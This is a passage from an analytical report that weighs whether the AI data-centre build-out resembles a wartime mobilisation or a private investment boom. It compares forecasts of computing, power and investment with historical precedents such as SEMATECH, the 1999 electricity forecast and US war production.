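SEMATECH, a consortium of fourteen American chip companies set up in the late 1980s, is a better precedent for his proposal. The companies chose the research and split the $200 million annual budget evenly with the Pentagon. In 1994 SEMATECH's board voted to stop taking federal money, so a partnership of this kind can end when companies no longer need it. But SEMATECH was tiny compared with the AI build-out and is a poor guide to running anything so large.

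In a CSIS essay on a second Manhattan Project, Major General Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen suggest that Reserve and National Guard units could help build data centres and power plants, and that some Army bases could host them. The Army could also protect the sites from spies and cyberattacks and train soldiers in skills that the AI industry needs. Kwon and Jensen recognise that AI differs from the bomb because its basic mathematics is already known and progress depends more on a large network of companies than on scientists in secluded laboratories. Kwon works at Army headquarters, so his support for a large Army role is not surprising, but most of what he and Jensen propose is assistance. Companies would still decide what to build, whereas General Leslie Groves ran the whole Manhattan Project.

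### What each claim predicts

A writer can also call the build-out a mobilisation without wanting the state to take charge. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) call it "one of the largest peacetime industrial mobilizations in history". They estimate that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on it in 2026, or 2% of US GDP. They want democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian countries, but they do not want the build-out as a whole to speed up. They argue that governments should mainly remove delays in permits and grid connections, and should not subsidise such a profitable industry. The word "peacetime" makes their claim much weaker than Aschenbrenner's, because the claim is about the size of the effort and leaves companies in charge of it.

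| Source | Is it very large? | Does rivalry make it urgent? | Should or will the state direct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Yes, over $1 trillion a year by 2027 | Yes, with China | It will by 2027–28, and it should |
| USCC (2024) | It should be, but no sum given | Yes, with China | It should, through contracts, funding and priority ratings |
| Department of Energy | Yes, by comparison with the Manhattan Project | Yes, a global race | Offers land to private developers |
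| Pham | Yes, $5.2 trillion of AI data centres worldwide by 2030 | Yes, with China | It should coordinate and share costs, with industry in the lead |
| CSIS | Yes, but no estimate | Yes, a race for AI leadership | The Army should help build, guard and train |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | Yes, 2% of US GDP in 2026 | Yes, between democracies and authoritarian states | No, it should mainly remove delays |

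The claim about size is the easiest to test. Aschenbrenner predicts that worldwide AI investment will pass $1 trillion in 2027 and reach about $2 trillion in 2028, when the largest training cluster will draw about 10 GW. He also expects American electricity production to grow by tens of per cent by the end of the decade. If spending levels off near 2% of GDP, his forecast will be wrong, but Carnegie's description of 2026 could still be accurate.

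If rivalry with China is driving the build-out, companies and governments should respond to China as well as to customers. Companies might keep building after revenue disappoints, or pay more to build at home or in allied countries. Governments might restrict chip exports at the cost of sales. Speed alone is poor evidence of rivalry, because companies would hurry to avoid the losses from delay even if China had no AI industry. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a typical 100 MW American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value.

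Aschenbrenner's prediction that the state will direct the build-out is harder to judge before its deadline, the end of 2028. He expects the leading developers to have merged into a national project by then, with Congress paying for much of the computing. Because he expects the change to come suddenly, a lack of government action in 2026 is only weak evidence against him. The Commission and Pham propose government action rather than predict it, so inaction would not refute them. Their case depends on whether private companies would fail to build enough computing and power in time on their own.

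## The case that it is a private investment boom or an ordinary technology trend

Economists who see an investment boom think companies are building because they expect customers to pay for AI. Pham and the Commission worry that private companies will build too little, but these economists worry that companies may build far more than customers want, as railway and telecoms companies did. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the economy profoundly but slowly, as electricity did. The Climate and Community Institute, a progressive think tank, thinks the state is already helping to build the data centres but has left companies in control of them.

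### Building ahead of revenue

Nobody has to direct an investment boom. Scarce chips and power tend to go to the companies that expect to earn the most from them, because those companies can offer the most. High prices also encourage suppliers to expand and users to economise. In *Understanding AI Energy Use*, the energy researchers Koomey and Masanet describe a similar response to scarcity. Companies bought whatever hardware they could get early in the boom, then began to take efficiency seriously once shortages held them back.

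Prices are a worse guide when a company's best decision depends on what its rivals do. The Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian think tank, treats AI investment as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to build data centres. With invented numbers, one company's profits might look like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
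|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Company builds | 5 | 1 |

The company earns more by building, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both build and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had held back.

The result depends on the payoff in the bottom right-hand corner, where both companies build. If AI sold so badly that this payoff was a loss of 1, a company would do better to hold back once its rival had built. Companies therefore overbuild in this way only while they believe that missing the market would cost them more than a glut.

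The Takshashila Institution calls the result a "productive bubble", in which investors lose money but leave something useful behind, as they did with railways and unused fibre-optic cable. ORF America's *Brains Over Brawn* also compares AI to the fibre boom, and says fibre investors were right about the future of the internet but wrong about "timing, scale, and capital discipline". The comparison overstates what AI would leave behind, because, as Arab News' *The AI bubble's shaky math* points out, fibre lasts while AI hardware loses its value quickly. Someone who bought a bankrupt data centre after five years would get a useful building and grid connection, but mostly outdated chips.

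Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, is much more pessimistic. Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, predicts that the boom will end in a crash, for four reasons:

- AI companies will not earn enough to justify more than $5 trillion of data centre investment over five years, because the cost of running models is rising faster than revenue and Chinese competition will push prices down.
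- They will have to borrow heavily to buy chips that could be obsolete in two or three years.
- Shortages of workers, equipment and grid connections could stretch the time needed to build a large data centre from about two years to seven or more.
- Larger models are bringing diminishing returns and will remain too unreliable for important work.

The first and third reasons conflict, because companies that cannot get transformers and grid connections will build less than they planned, which makes a glut less likely. Delays could still ruin a company that has borrowed to buy chips it cannot power. The fourth reason has become less convincing. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are not AI enthusiasts, saw mounting evidence by May 2026 that AI agents could work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck.

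Storm also points to share prices. In November 2025, the large American companies in the S&P 500 index were worth over 40 times their average earnings of the previous ten years. That ratio had passed 30 only five other times since 1871, and each time prices later fell by at least 20%. But this time it had been above 30 for nearly two years, so the ratio is a poor guide to when prices will fall. In a later paper, Storm still calls the boom a bubble and doubts that AI companies' business models will ever be profitable.

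In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?* (2025), the interviewee calls the scale of the build-out "absolutely necessary" in the long run and says it is probably moving too slowly. But some suppliers have raised money to build data centres because OpenAI has promised to pay them $100 billion later. If OpenAI's revenue does not grow fast enough, those suppliers could fail even if demand for AI arrives a few years afterwards.

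Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Maybe there is no AI bubble*, wonders whether this reasoning applies, since investors keep paying for data centres even though AI companies make no profit. He suggests that if the bubble never bursts, it may not be a bubble, and classical economics may be the wrong way to understand it. He may be right, but a few years without a crash are weak evidence, because investors can fund losses for a long time while they expect profits later.

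Pham's point that profits leave out the national benefit of staying ahead of China is a better answer for supporters of mobilisation. A build-out too large to be profitable for investors could still be smaller than the country needs. But this is an argument for public funding, and it does not show that national rivalry motivates companies now.

If the investment-boom view is right, companies will cut orders when revenue disappoints or lenders want higher interest, even if China is catching up, and shareholders and lenders will bear most of the losses. If a government stepped in to keep construction going, that would be evidence of an industrial mobilisation. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the company might need a government loan guarantee, though she soon said it was not seeking one.

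### How quickly people take up AI

Narayanan and Kapoor, who published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025, expect AI's effects to be slow even if the models keep improving quickly, because a better model removes only one of several obstacles. Many readers took the essay to mean that AI progress would stall, and interest in the essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people that August. The pair corrected this misreading in September in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology.

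*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan for the World Bank, separates four stages in AI's development and adoption. Researchers develop a method, such as large language models. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Early users try it on simple jobs. Finally, people and organisations adapt to it, which can mean changing habits, management and laws. Air traffic control shows how long the last stage can take, since it still relies on mid-20th-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks.

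Narayanan's main analogy is the electrification of factories. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

People disagree about how fast AI is spreading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that Americans have adopted it faster than they adopted the internet or the personal computer. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) finds that 39–45% of adults were using generative AI in its fifth and sixth years, about the same as the share of households with internet access in the internet's fifth year. Personal computers took 22 years to reach that share, and electric service took 26.

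The two comparisons draw on surveys by the same economists, and much of the difference comes from their starting dates. The safety report counts from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, while *AI and the Two Margins of Work* counts from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, in February 2019. AI has spread faster than the internet when measured from the first date, and about as fast when measured from the second. From either date, it has spread much faster than electricity.

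Narayanan and Kapoor think such comparisons measure the wrong thing, because having used a chatbot is very different from reorganising work around it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% in a year.

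The first of these figures is weaker evidence than it looks. Use of thinking models rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so many people had probably just not changed a setting. The slow change among doctors and the differences between industries are better evidence. The safety report puts reported use at 18% in the American information sector and 1.4% in construction and agriculture.

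People who predict faster adoption reply that AI, unlike electric motors, could help with its own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out this argument and cites Aschenbrenner for it. An advanced system might learn a job as a new employee does, adapt to the way an office already works, and fix the problems that delay its own use. Competition between companies and between countries would add to the pressure to adopt it. The argument is plausible for work done entirely on computers, but less so where the delay comes from a regulator, a court or a trade union, because even a cleverer system would still need their consent.

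Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This is logically sound, since effects that start slowly could still become extraordinary. But Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on obstacles outside the AI system, which they say would remain even if AI could improve its own design. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to do that.

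Kapoor and Narayanan also reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued in May 2026 that controls on the bomb were at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to get, whereas the basic techniques of AI are widely known and a rival state can match the best models within months. If that is right, a national AGI project would gain a short lead at great expense. But they may go too far in saying that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, since the best models need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips that very few factories can make.

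The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related objection to a race. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* summarises his work as arguing that past technological revolutions favoured the great powers that spread a new technology through their whole economy, not necessarily the country that invented it first. On that account, training staff and changing regulations could matter more to the rivalry with China than the size of the largest training cluster.

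None of this shows how much computing power companies will need. Demand for computing could grow very fast even if most people adopt AI slowly, provided a few users run much heavier tasks. Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised the evidence, but noted that the agents had used 2.6 billion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Someone who used 10,000 tokens a day in a chatbot would need more than 700 years to use that many. The gap is still enormous after allowing for the fact that agents often reread the same text, which takes less computing than processing new text.

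Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's economic effects will build up over decades and that AI companies will put more effort into products and helping customers use them. Rapid productivity gains across many regulated industries would be evidence against their view. If they are right and companies have planned for faster effects, the overbuilding that Storm fears becomes more likely.

### The electricity forecast of 1999

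People have overestimated the electricity needs of computing before. In May 1999 Peter Huber, a lawyer and writer, and Mark Mills, an energy consultant, published "Dig more coal: the PCs are coming" in *Forbes*. They estimated that the internet used 8% of American electricity and all computing used 13%. They thought half the grid's output could be powering the digital economy within a decade.

Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked each assumption. Huber and Mills had assumed, for example, that a personal computer and its attached equipment drew about 1,000 watts, when a typical computer and monitor drew less than 200. Correcting the figures cut the estimate of the internet's share of the country's electricity by a factor of about eight, to 1%. A fuller study from the laboratory in 2001 put all office and network equipment at about 2%, or 3% with telecoms equipment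 and the manufacture of electronics. Ten years after the article, computing used far less than half of the country's electricity.

The episode is a good reason to check the wattage and number of machines behind any alarming forecast. Extending past trends can also mislead. Data centres' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, according to Koomey and Masanet. If it had kept doubling every five years, it would have grown another sixfold by 2018. Instead, the doubling prompted companies to work on efficiency. Growth slowed between 2005 and 2010, and electricity use grew little from 2010 to 2018.

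But the precedent is a weaker guide to the present boom, because Huber and Mills were wrong about how much electricity computers were already using, whereas today's main disagreements are about the future. Demand is also clearly rising. Koomey and Masanet cite estimates that data centres' share of the world's electricity rose from about 1% in 2020 to 1.5% in 2024. Most such figures come from models of the equipment in use, but meter readings from Ireland's Central Statistics Office show data centres' share of the country's metered electricity rising from 5% in 2015 to 21% in 2023.

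The savings of the 2010s will also be hard to repeat. Much of the improvement came from moving work out of half-idle company server rooms into large cloud sites with better cooling, and a site whose overhead is already 10% can save little more by reducing it. Chips are also improving more slowly. Koomey and Masanet report that computing's energy efficiency doubled about every 1.6 years before 2000 and every 2.6 years afterwards, which works out to gains of about 54% and then 31% a year. At the later rate, electricity use stays flat only if computing grows by no more than 31% a year, and frontier training compute has been growing several times faster.

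Koomey and Masanet object to studies that take AI's success for granted and present one future as if it were known, though they do not claim that the 2010s will repeat themselves. Demand could fall short if businesses see poor returns or users find AI's answers unreliable, and smaller models or better hardware could do the same work with less electricity. Many projections have data centre electricity use doubling or tripling in five to ten years, which could mean growth of between 7% and 25% a year. Koomey and Masanet advise caution even about the modest projections.

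Servers with AI chips used about 15% of data centres' electricity in 2024, which was only 0.2% of the world's total. But the global share doesn't reflect the demand on a town's grid when it has to supply a gigawatt campus.

Koomey and Masanet partly agree with Aschenbrenner that companies will use efficiency gains to do more computing, since AI researchers have often used such gains to build larger models. But they think demand is rising because the technology is new and spreading quickly, and reject the idea that efficiency inevitably increases energy use. The difference matters because if demand levelled off, better chips would reduce the electricity AI needs, and some of the power stations built for it would need other customers.

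### Public support and private control

Economists who describe a private boom can understate the state's role. *AI First*, a report by Yau, Haugen and colleagues for the Climate and Community Institute, argues that the build-out depends on public policy at every stage and that companies have captured the state's power for their own ends. The government promotes AI as a national priority, buys it for the armed forces, relaxes environmental rules and keeps old power stations open. It also helps to pay for the build-out through grants, loans and tax breaks.

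Several of their examples are substantial. The CHIPS Act of 2022 has provided more than $40 billion in grants and loans to 52 semiconductor projects. The Trump administration has ordered six coal, oil and gas plants to keep running past their planned retirement, sometimes against their operators' wishes. The administration also lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island that will supply Microsoft's data centres.

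Yau and colleagues argue that the build-out lacks a public purpose. The government helped to pay for chip factories without saying what the chips should be for, so manufacturers make whatever is most profitable, which at the moment is AI chips. Tax law also lets a company deduct the whole cost of data centre equipment in its first year, whether or not the data centre serves a public need. The wartime write-offs applied only to plants that the government had approved.

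The largest sums Yau and colleagues cite may overstate public support. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta paid $49.7 billion less federal tax in 2025 than the standard 21% rate would have required, and their effective rate was 4.9%. Part of that saving is probably only a delay, because a company that deducts the full cost of a server this year cannot deduct it again later. That part is more like an interest-free loan than a gift. Yau and colleagues also count the low corporate tax rate as support for data centres worth trillions of dollars, although every profitable company gets it. Their claim that delaying the closure of fossil fuel plants could enable hundreds of billions of dollars in data centre revenue is based on sales, which are far larger than the value of the help.

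Their central point does not depend on these totals. They most directly attack the term "AI race", which in their view makes a decision by investors look like a national necessity. The same criticism applies to talk of a new Manhattan Project. In the AI build-out, they argue, companies choose the goal and the government removes obstacles. Even so, local opposition helped to block or stall 48 data centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025, which would be surprising in a country mobilised for war.

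Yau and colleagues think the current American grid could not serve the projected data centres without "something akin to a 'wartime mobilization'". They admire how quickly the state and private capital can build when they work together, and would like the same capacity to go into clean energy, housing and public transport.

Pham would reply that the combination of public money and private management won the war, but that account leaves out the state's control. Aschenbrenner shares these critics' distrust of private control of AI. But he wants the state to take over to win the race, while Yau and colleagues want the state to slow the build-out and do not accept that there is a race worth winning.

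If Yau and colleagues are right, public support will keep growing while companies still decide what to build and for whom. A slump would be the clearest test, because they would expect the government to protect AI companies that seem "too strategic to fail" and ask for little control in return. The wartime state at least owned the plants whose risk it carried.

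## How fast computing and power have grown

Aschenbrenner extended past growth to 2030, while Koomey and Masanet warned against doing the same with electricity. Both arguments depend on how fast AI has grown so far. Researchers have measured that growth by the size of training runs, the largest machines and sites, the chips sold worldwide and data centres' electricity use. The growth rates they found range from 17% a year to about fivefold a year.

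### Training runs

The training compute of notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). For frontier language models, Epoch AI puts the growth at about fivefold a year since 2020, while its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a range of four- to fivefold. Over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 1,000, and fivefold growth by more than 3,000.

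Public estimates of training compute are sparse after early 2025, because few developers of closed models (those they do not release for others to run) publish enough for outsiders to make them. *Power & grid demand*, an anonymous page on datacenters-builtforai.pages.dev that draws on Epoch AI's database, lists the largest known training runs. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is still first on the list with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and none of the top entries is a 2026 model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The fivefold trend may have continued through 2026, but no public estimate confirms it.

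Training compute can be a misleading measure of a developer's need for chips. In the same list, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. GPT-5, which came out six months later and was more capable, took about a sixth as much. A developer can improve a model through better data and methods, or by letting it work longer on each answer. Although training compute fell between these two models, OpenAI's total computing capacity grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

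### The largest machines and sites

Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Computing speed grew 2.5-fold a year, with more chips and better chips contributing about equally. Power needs doubled every 12 or 13 months, and hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year. By March 2025 the leading machine, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, needed about 300 MW and had cost about $7 billion.

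The 90% interval for annual growth in computing speed is narrow, at 2.4- to 2.7-fold, but it does not account for machines missing from the data. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The growth rate also depends on the starting year. Summit, a government supercomputer at Oak Ridge, was the leading machine in 2019. Colossus was just over 50 times as fast six years later, which is growth of only 1.9-fold a year. Several machines from 2017 and 2018 were also well above the later trend, so a longer series might show slower growth.

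During the same years, companies' share of the computing in the dataset rose from 40% to 80%, while the share held by governments and universities fell below 20%. In the 1940s, by contrast, the government's share of industrial plant rose.

Epoch AI's data on the largest single site start in August 2024. Since then, Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each held the record for the most computing power at one site. Epoch AI estimates that this record doubled every seven months up to May 2026, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. When it varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, it got rates from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. That range includes the supercomputer study's rate of 2.5-fold a year, so it is not clear that growth has sped up.

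Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power doubled every ten months, growing 2.3-fold a year (90% interval: 1.9 to 2.7). The estimate is based on only six records, and two of them were set when Amazon's New Carlisle site broke its own record.

Epoch AI has since raised its figures for Colossus 2 from 946 to 1,246 MW and from 1.11 million to 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which puts the site ahead of New Carlisle on both measures. In June, Epoch AI had expected no site to be much larger than 1.1 million H100-equivalents until the second half of 2027. Extending the earlier trends to late November 2026 gives about 1.4 million H100-equivalents and 1.4 GW, so the record for computing is still on trend and the record for power is about 10% below trend.

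### The world's chips and electricity

The global stock of AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents, has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's sales data. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. The largest site at the time had the equivalent of 470,000, so even a training run that used the whole site would have taken just over 2% of the world's supply.

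Growth in the stock of computing has probably been slowing slightly. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while additions were 2.7 times those in 2024. If additions keep growing at that pace, growth in the stock will gradually fall towards 2.7-fold a year. The earliest figures are the least reliable, because some chips in use in 2022 were bought before the series began. If the series omits some of them, it overstates the early growth.

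Estimates of how much power these chips need vary with what they include. In January, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported over 10 GW, based on Epoch AI's data. Later that month, Epoch AI estimated about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. The lower figure is probably for the chips alone. For the higher one, Epoch AI multiplied the chips' power by 2.5 to cover networking, cooling and other equipment.

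Electricity use by all data centres has grown far more slowly. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that it rose 17%, from 415 TWh in 2024 to 485 TWh in 2025. At that rate, it would double in about four and a half years.

Much of the slower growth comes from counting AI together with data centres' other work. AI servers used about 62 TWh in 2024, or 15% of data-centre electricity. If AI accounted for all of the next year's 70 TWh increase in data-centre use, its own use would have roughly doubled to 132 TWh.

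The estimate of 30 GW gives a similar result. If AI's power capacity doubled during 2025, it averaged about 22 GW over the year. At a typical draw of 60–80% of capacity, AI would have used 115–150 TWh. Both calculations are rough because one starts from servers and the other from whole sites, including some chips that were not yet running. But AI's electricity use could plausibly double in a year when the total for all data centres rose by only 17%.

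| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Range or main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | Since 2020 | 4–5× | Few estimates for closed models after early 2025 |
| Leading supercomputers, computing speed | 2019–25 | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7× |
| Leading supercomputers, power | 2019–25 | 1.9–2.0× | Data cover 10–20% of capacity |
| Leading supercomputers, hardware cost | 2019–25 | 1.9× | Data cover 10–20% of capacity |
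| Largest site, computing | August 2024 to May 2026 | 3.3× | 2.3–5.1× |
| Largest site, IT power | August 2024 to June 2026 | 2.3× | 1.9–2.7× |
| World stock of AI chips, in H100-equivalents | Since 2022 | 3.3× | 2.7–4.1× |
| Electricity use, all data centres | 2024 to 2025 | 1.17× | Only one year of growth |

### Whether the rates fit together

If a site's computing grows 3.3-fold a year and its power 2.3-fold, its computing per megawatt must grow 1.43-fold. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the yearly improvement in AI hardware's energy efficiency at almost the same rate, roughly 40%. The supercomputer figures are consistent too. Pilz and colleagues found that efficiency improved 1.34-fold a year, and power that doubles every 13 months grows 1.9-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives the 2.5-fold yearly growth in computing speed.

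The agreement for sites is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI estimates most sites' computing capacity from their power and the efficiency of the chips it thinks they use, so the two series would tend to agree even if both were wrong.

Individual sites also differ widely in efficiency. Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, held the record in August 2024 with about 340 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Colossus 1 took the record the following month with about 720, and Colossus 2 now has about 1,180. Efficiency improved by 73% a year from Papillion to Colossus 2, but by 25% a year from Colossus 1 to Colossus 2. New Carlisle, at about 790, is only slightly more efficient than Colossus 1 was two years earlier. The 40% figure is a reasonable average for the industry, but it is of little use for predicting the efficiency of the next record site.

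Comparisons between countries can go wrong for the same reason. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 150 MW of IT power in February 2026, about 16% of what Colossus 2 had that summer. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the Horinger site's computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. Comparing China and the United States by megawatts alone would therefore overstate China's AI computing.

Epoch AI estimates the growth of OpenAI's computing in two ways. The first starts from OpenAI's disclosure that its data centre capacity rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. Converting this capacity into chips using Nvidia's sales mix gives the 4.5-fold growth in computing during 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also estimates OpenAI's computing from its reported spending on cloud services. This second method gives nearly the same total for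 the end of 2025 but a higher one for the end of 2024, so growth during the year is only 3.2-fold. Epoch AI prefers the first method because it needs fewer assumptions, but the gap between the results shows that a growth rate calculated from two estimated totals can be unreliable.

### What the frontier developers use

Frontier developers' computing power can grow at a different rate from that of the whole industry. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, or 6.1 million in total. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because outsiders do not know how each parent company divides its chips between frontier AI, advertising systems and other uses.

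If new chips take three months to install, about 16 million H100-equivalents were working at the time, and the five developers used 38% of them. If installation takes six months, 12 million were working and their share was about half. Developers of smaller models, companies that run freely available models, and systems that choose advertisements and videos probably used much of the rest.

These other users help explain how OpenAI could grow about fourfold a year while the world's stock only tripled. OpenAI was taking a larger share of the supply. A company that starts with a small share can keep that up for several years, but it eventually has to slow down or depend on faster chip production.

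Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between inference and research (including training). If final training runs took under a quarter of the research half, as an earlier Epoch AI comparison suggests, they used less than an eighth of OpenAI's computing. Anthropic spent most of its computing money in 2025 on research and training, so inference took a smaller share there than at OpenAI.

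Because of this split, demand for chips and power could keep growing even if training runs stopped getting larger. A company with more users needs more inference, and researchers can always run more experiments. A slowdown in the published training figures would therefore be poor evidence that the build-out was ending.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast against the record

At first sight, Aschenbrenner's forecasts for 2024 and 2026 were very accurate.

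| | Computing (H100-equivalents) | Power |
|---|---|---|
| **Aschenbrenner's cluster for 2024** | 100,000 | 100 MW |
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 | 139 MW |
| **Aschenbrenner's cluster for 2026** | 1,000,000 | 1,000 MW |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, late 2026 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, late 2026 | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |

But he was forecasting training clusters, whereas these are whole sites. Epoch AI warns that a company may not use a site as one cluster even if it links all the servers. Colossus 2 serves at least three companies: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a coding tool. A developer could also link several sites into one cluster, though this is uncommon and nobody has publicly shown it at the largest scale.

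The known training runs are much smaller than the sites. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* uses Epoch AI's model database to put the largest at just over 100 MW, about 20 times what OpenAI's GPT-3 needed in 2020. EPRI estimated around 150 MW for Grok 3. Both figures are close to the cluster Aschenbrenner expected for 2024 and far below the one he expected for 2026. They leave out any larger run that a company has kept secret.

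A larger run is possible with existing hardware. If training compute had kept growing four- to fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest run of late 2026 would be about 3–4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40% utilisation and 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each H100-equivalent, all of Colossus 2 could complete that run in under three months. It is unknown whether any developer has trained a model at that scale. Aschenbrenner correctly forecast the size of the largest sites, but his forecast for training clusters remains unconfirmed.

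He was also closer on the growth of computing than of power. He assumed a fixed 1 kW per H100-equivalent, so his projections for both rose about 3.2-fold a year. In the recorded data, computing has grown 3.3-fold a year, but power only 2.3-fold. His figure for power in 2026 still looks good, partly because the largest sites already drew more than 100 MW in 2024, but the same error in the growth rate would matter much more by 2030.

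### The speed test

Production figures show whether AI is growing at a wartime pace, but they cannot settle the speed test, which concerns shares of national output. The yearly growth rates below are calculated from Tassava's figures for American output between 1939 and 1943.

| Series | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, in H100-equivalents | Since 2022 | 3.3× |
| US munitions output | 1939–43 | 2.5× |
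| US aircraft output | 1939–43 | 2.3× |
| Largest AI site, IT power | August 2024 to June 2026 | 2.3× |
| Chips in leading AI supercomputers | 2019–25 | 1.6× |
| US aluminium output | 1939–43 | Under 1.6× |
| US steel output | 1939–43 | 1.2× |

AI computing has grown faster than American munitions output did, but part of that growth comes from better chips rather than more of them. Power is a fairer measure of physical construction, and the largest site's power has grown about as fast as aircraft output did. The number of chips in leading supercomputers has grown more slowly, though a modern AI processor is larger and more complex than one from 2019.

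Both growth rates look more impressive because they started from a low base. The United States made few weapons in 1939, and there were few large AI sites before 2024. Wartime growth slowed as output rose, falling to 78% for munitions in 1943. AI growth has not slowed as clearly, but the data on sites cover little more than two years.

Companies also build quickly. xAI got Colossus running in 122 days by supplementing an 8 MW grid connection with about a dozen gas turbines, according to Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025*. Epoch AI (2025) found that sites of about 1 GW can take two years or less, about as long as the Army needed to set up Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos.

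Investment in computing infrastructure rose from 0.7% to 1.4% of American GDP by early 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is a gain of 0.7 percentage points, compared with 31 or 32 points for military spending between 1941 and 1943. AI output is growing as fast as output did in the war economy, but investment is rising far too slowly as a share of GDP to pass the speed test.

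## Models of how far computing and power will grow

AI's computing and power use cannot keep doubling at least once a year, and forecasters disagree about what will slow the growth. The simplest models extend past trends. Others are based on how much suppliers can deliver, how long investors will wait for revenue, how quickly earlier technologies spread, or how much an economy would invest if AI made it richer. Some models forecast the power used by the largest training run, and others forecast the total for all the AI data centres in a country, which could easily be ten times as much.

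### Extending the trend

EPRI and Epoch AI's August 2025 forecast uses the identity from the first section, which divides growth in training compute by growth in energy efficiency and training duration. EPRI assumes that compute will keep growing 4.2-fold a year, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9. It expects efficiency to improve by 33–52% a year. The lower figure is an average of two historical estimates, and the higher one adds a doubling over five years as developers move from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Training runs would lengthen by 10–20% a year, much less than before, because many already last about 100 days.

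Repeated random draws of growth rates from these ranges give a central estimate of 2.6-fold growth in power a year, with 80% of results between 2.2 and 2.9. Power for the largest training run would rise from about 100 MW in early 2025 to 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. The 2030 range spans a factor of four because modest differences in annual growth compound.

The method's main weakness is that it treats compute and duration as independent, although a company that can no longer lengthen its runs may accept slower growth in compute. EPRI therefore also extrapolates the historical growth in power, 2.2-fold a year, to get the low end of the forecast. Neither version accounts for limits on electricity supply.

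On this forecast, the largest run of late 2026 should draw roughly 400–700 MW. The largest runs that outsiders can estimate drew 100–150 MW, but those runs date from 2025, too early to test the forecast. The forecast would be wrong if the largest run of 2028 drew well under 1 GW.

For total AI capacity in the United States, EPRI compared four growth rates.

| What continues to grow | Growth in AI power per year | US AI capacity in 2030 |
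|---|---|---|
| Installed computing, at 2.3× a year, less efficiency gains | 64% | 60 GW |
| AI chip production, at an ambitious rate | 70% | 70 GW |
| Hyperscalers' capital expenditure, at its 2025 rate | 40% | 50 GW |
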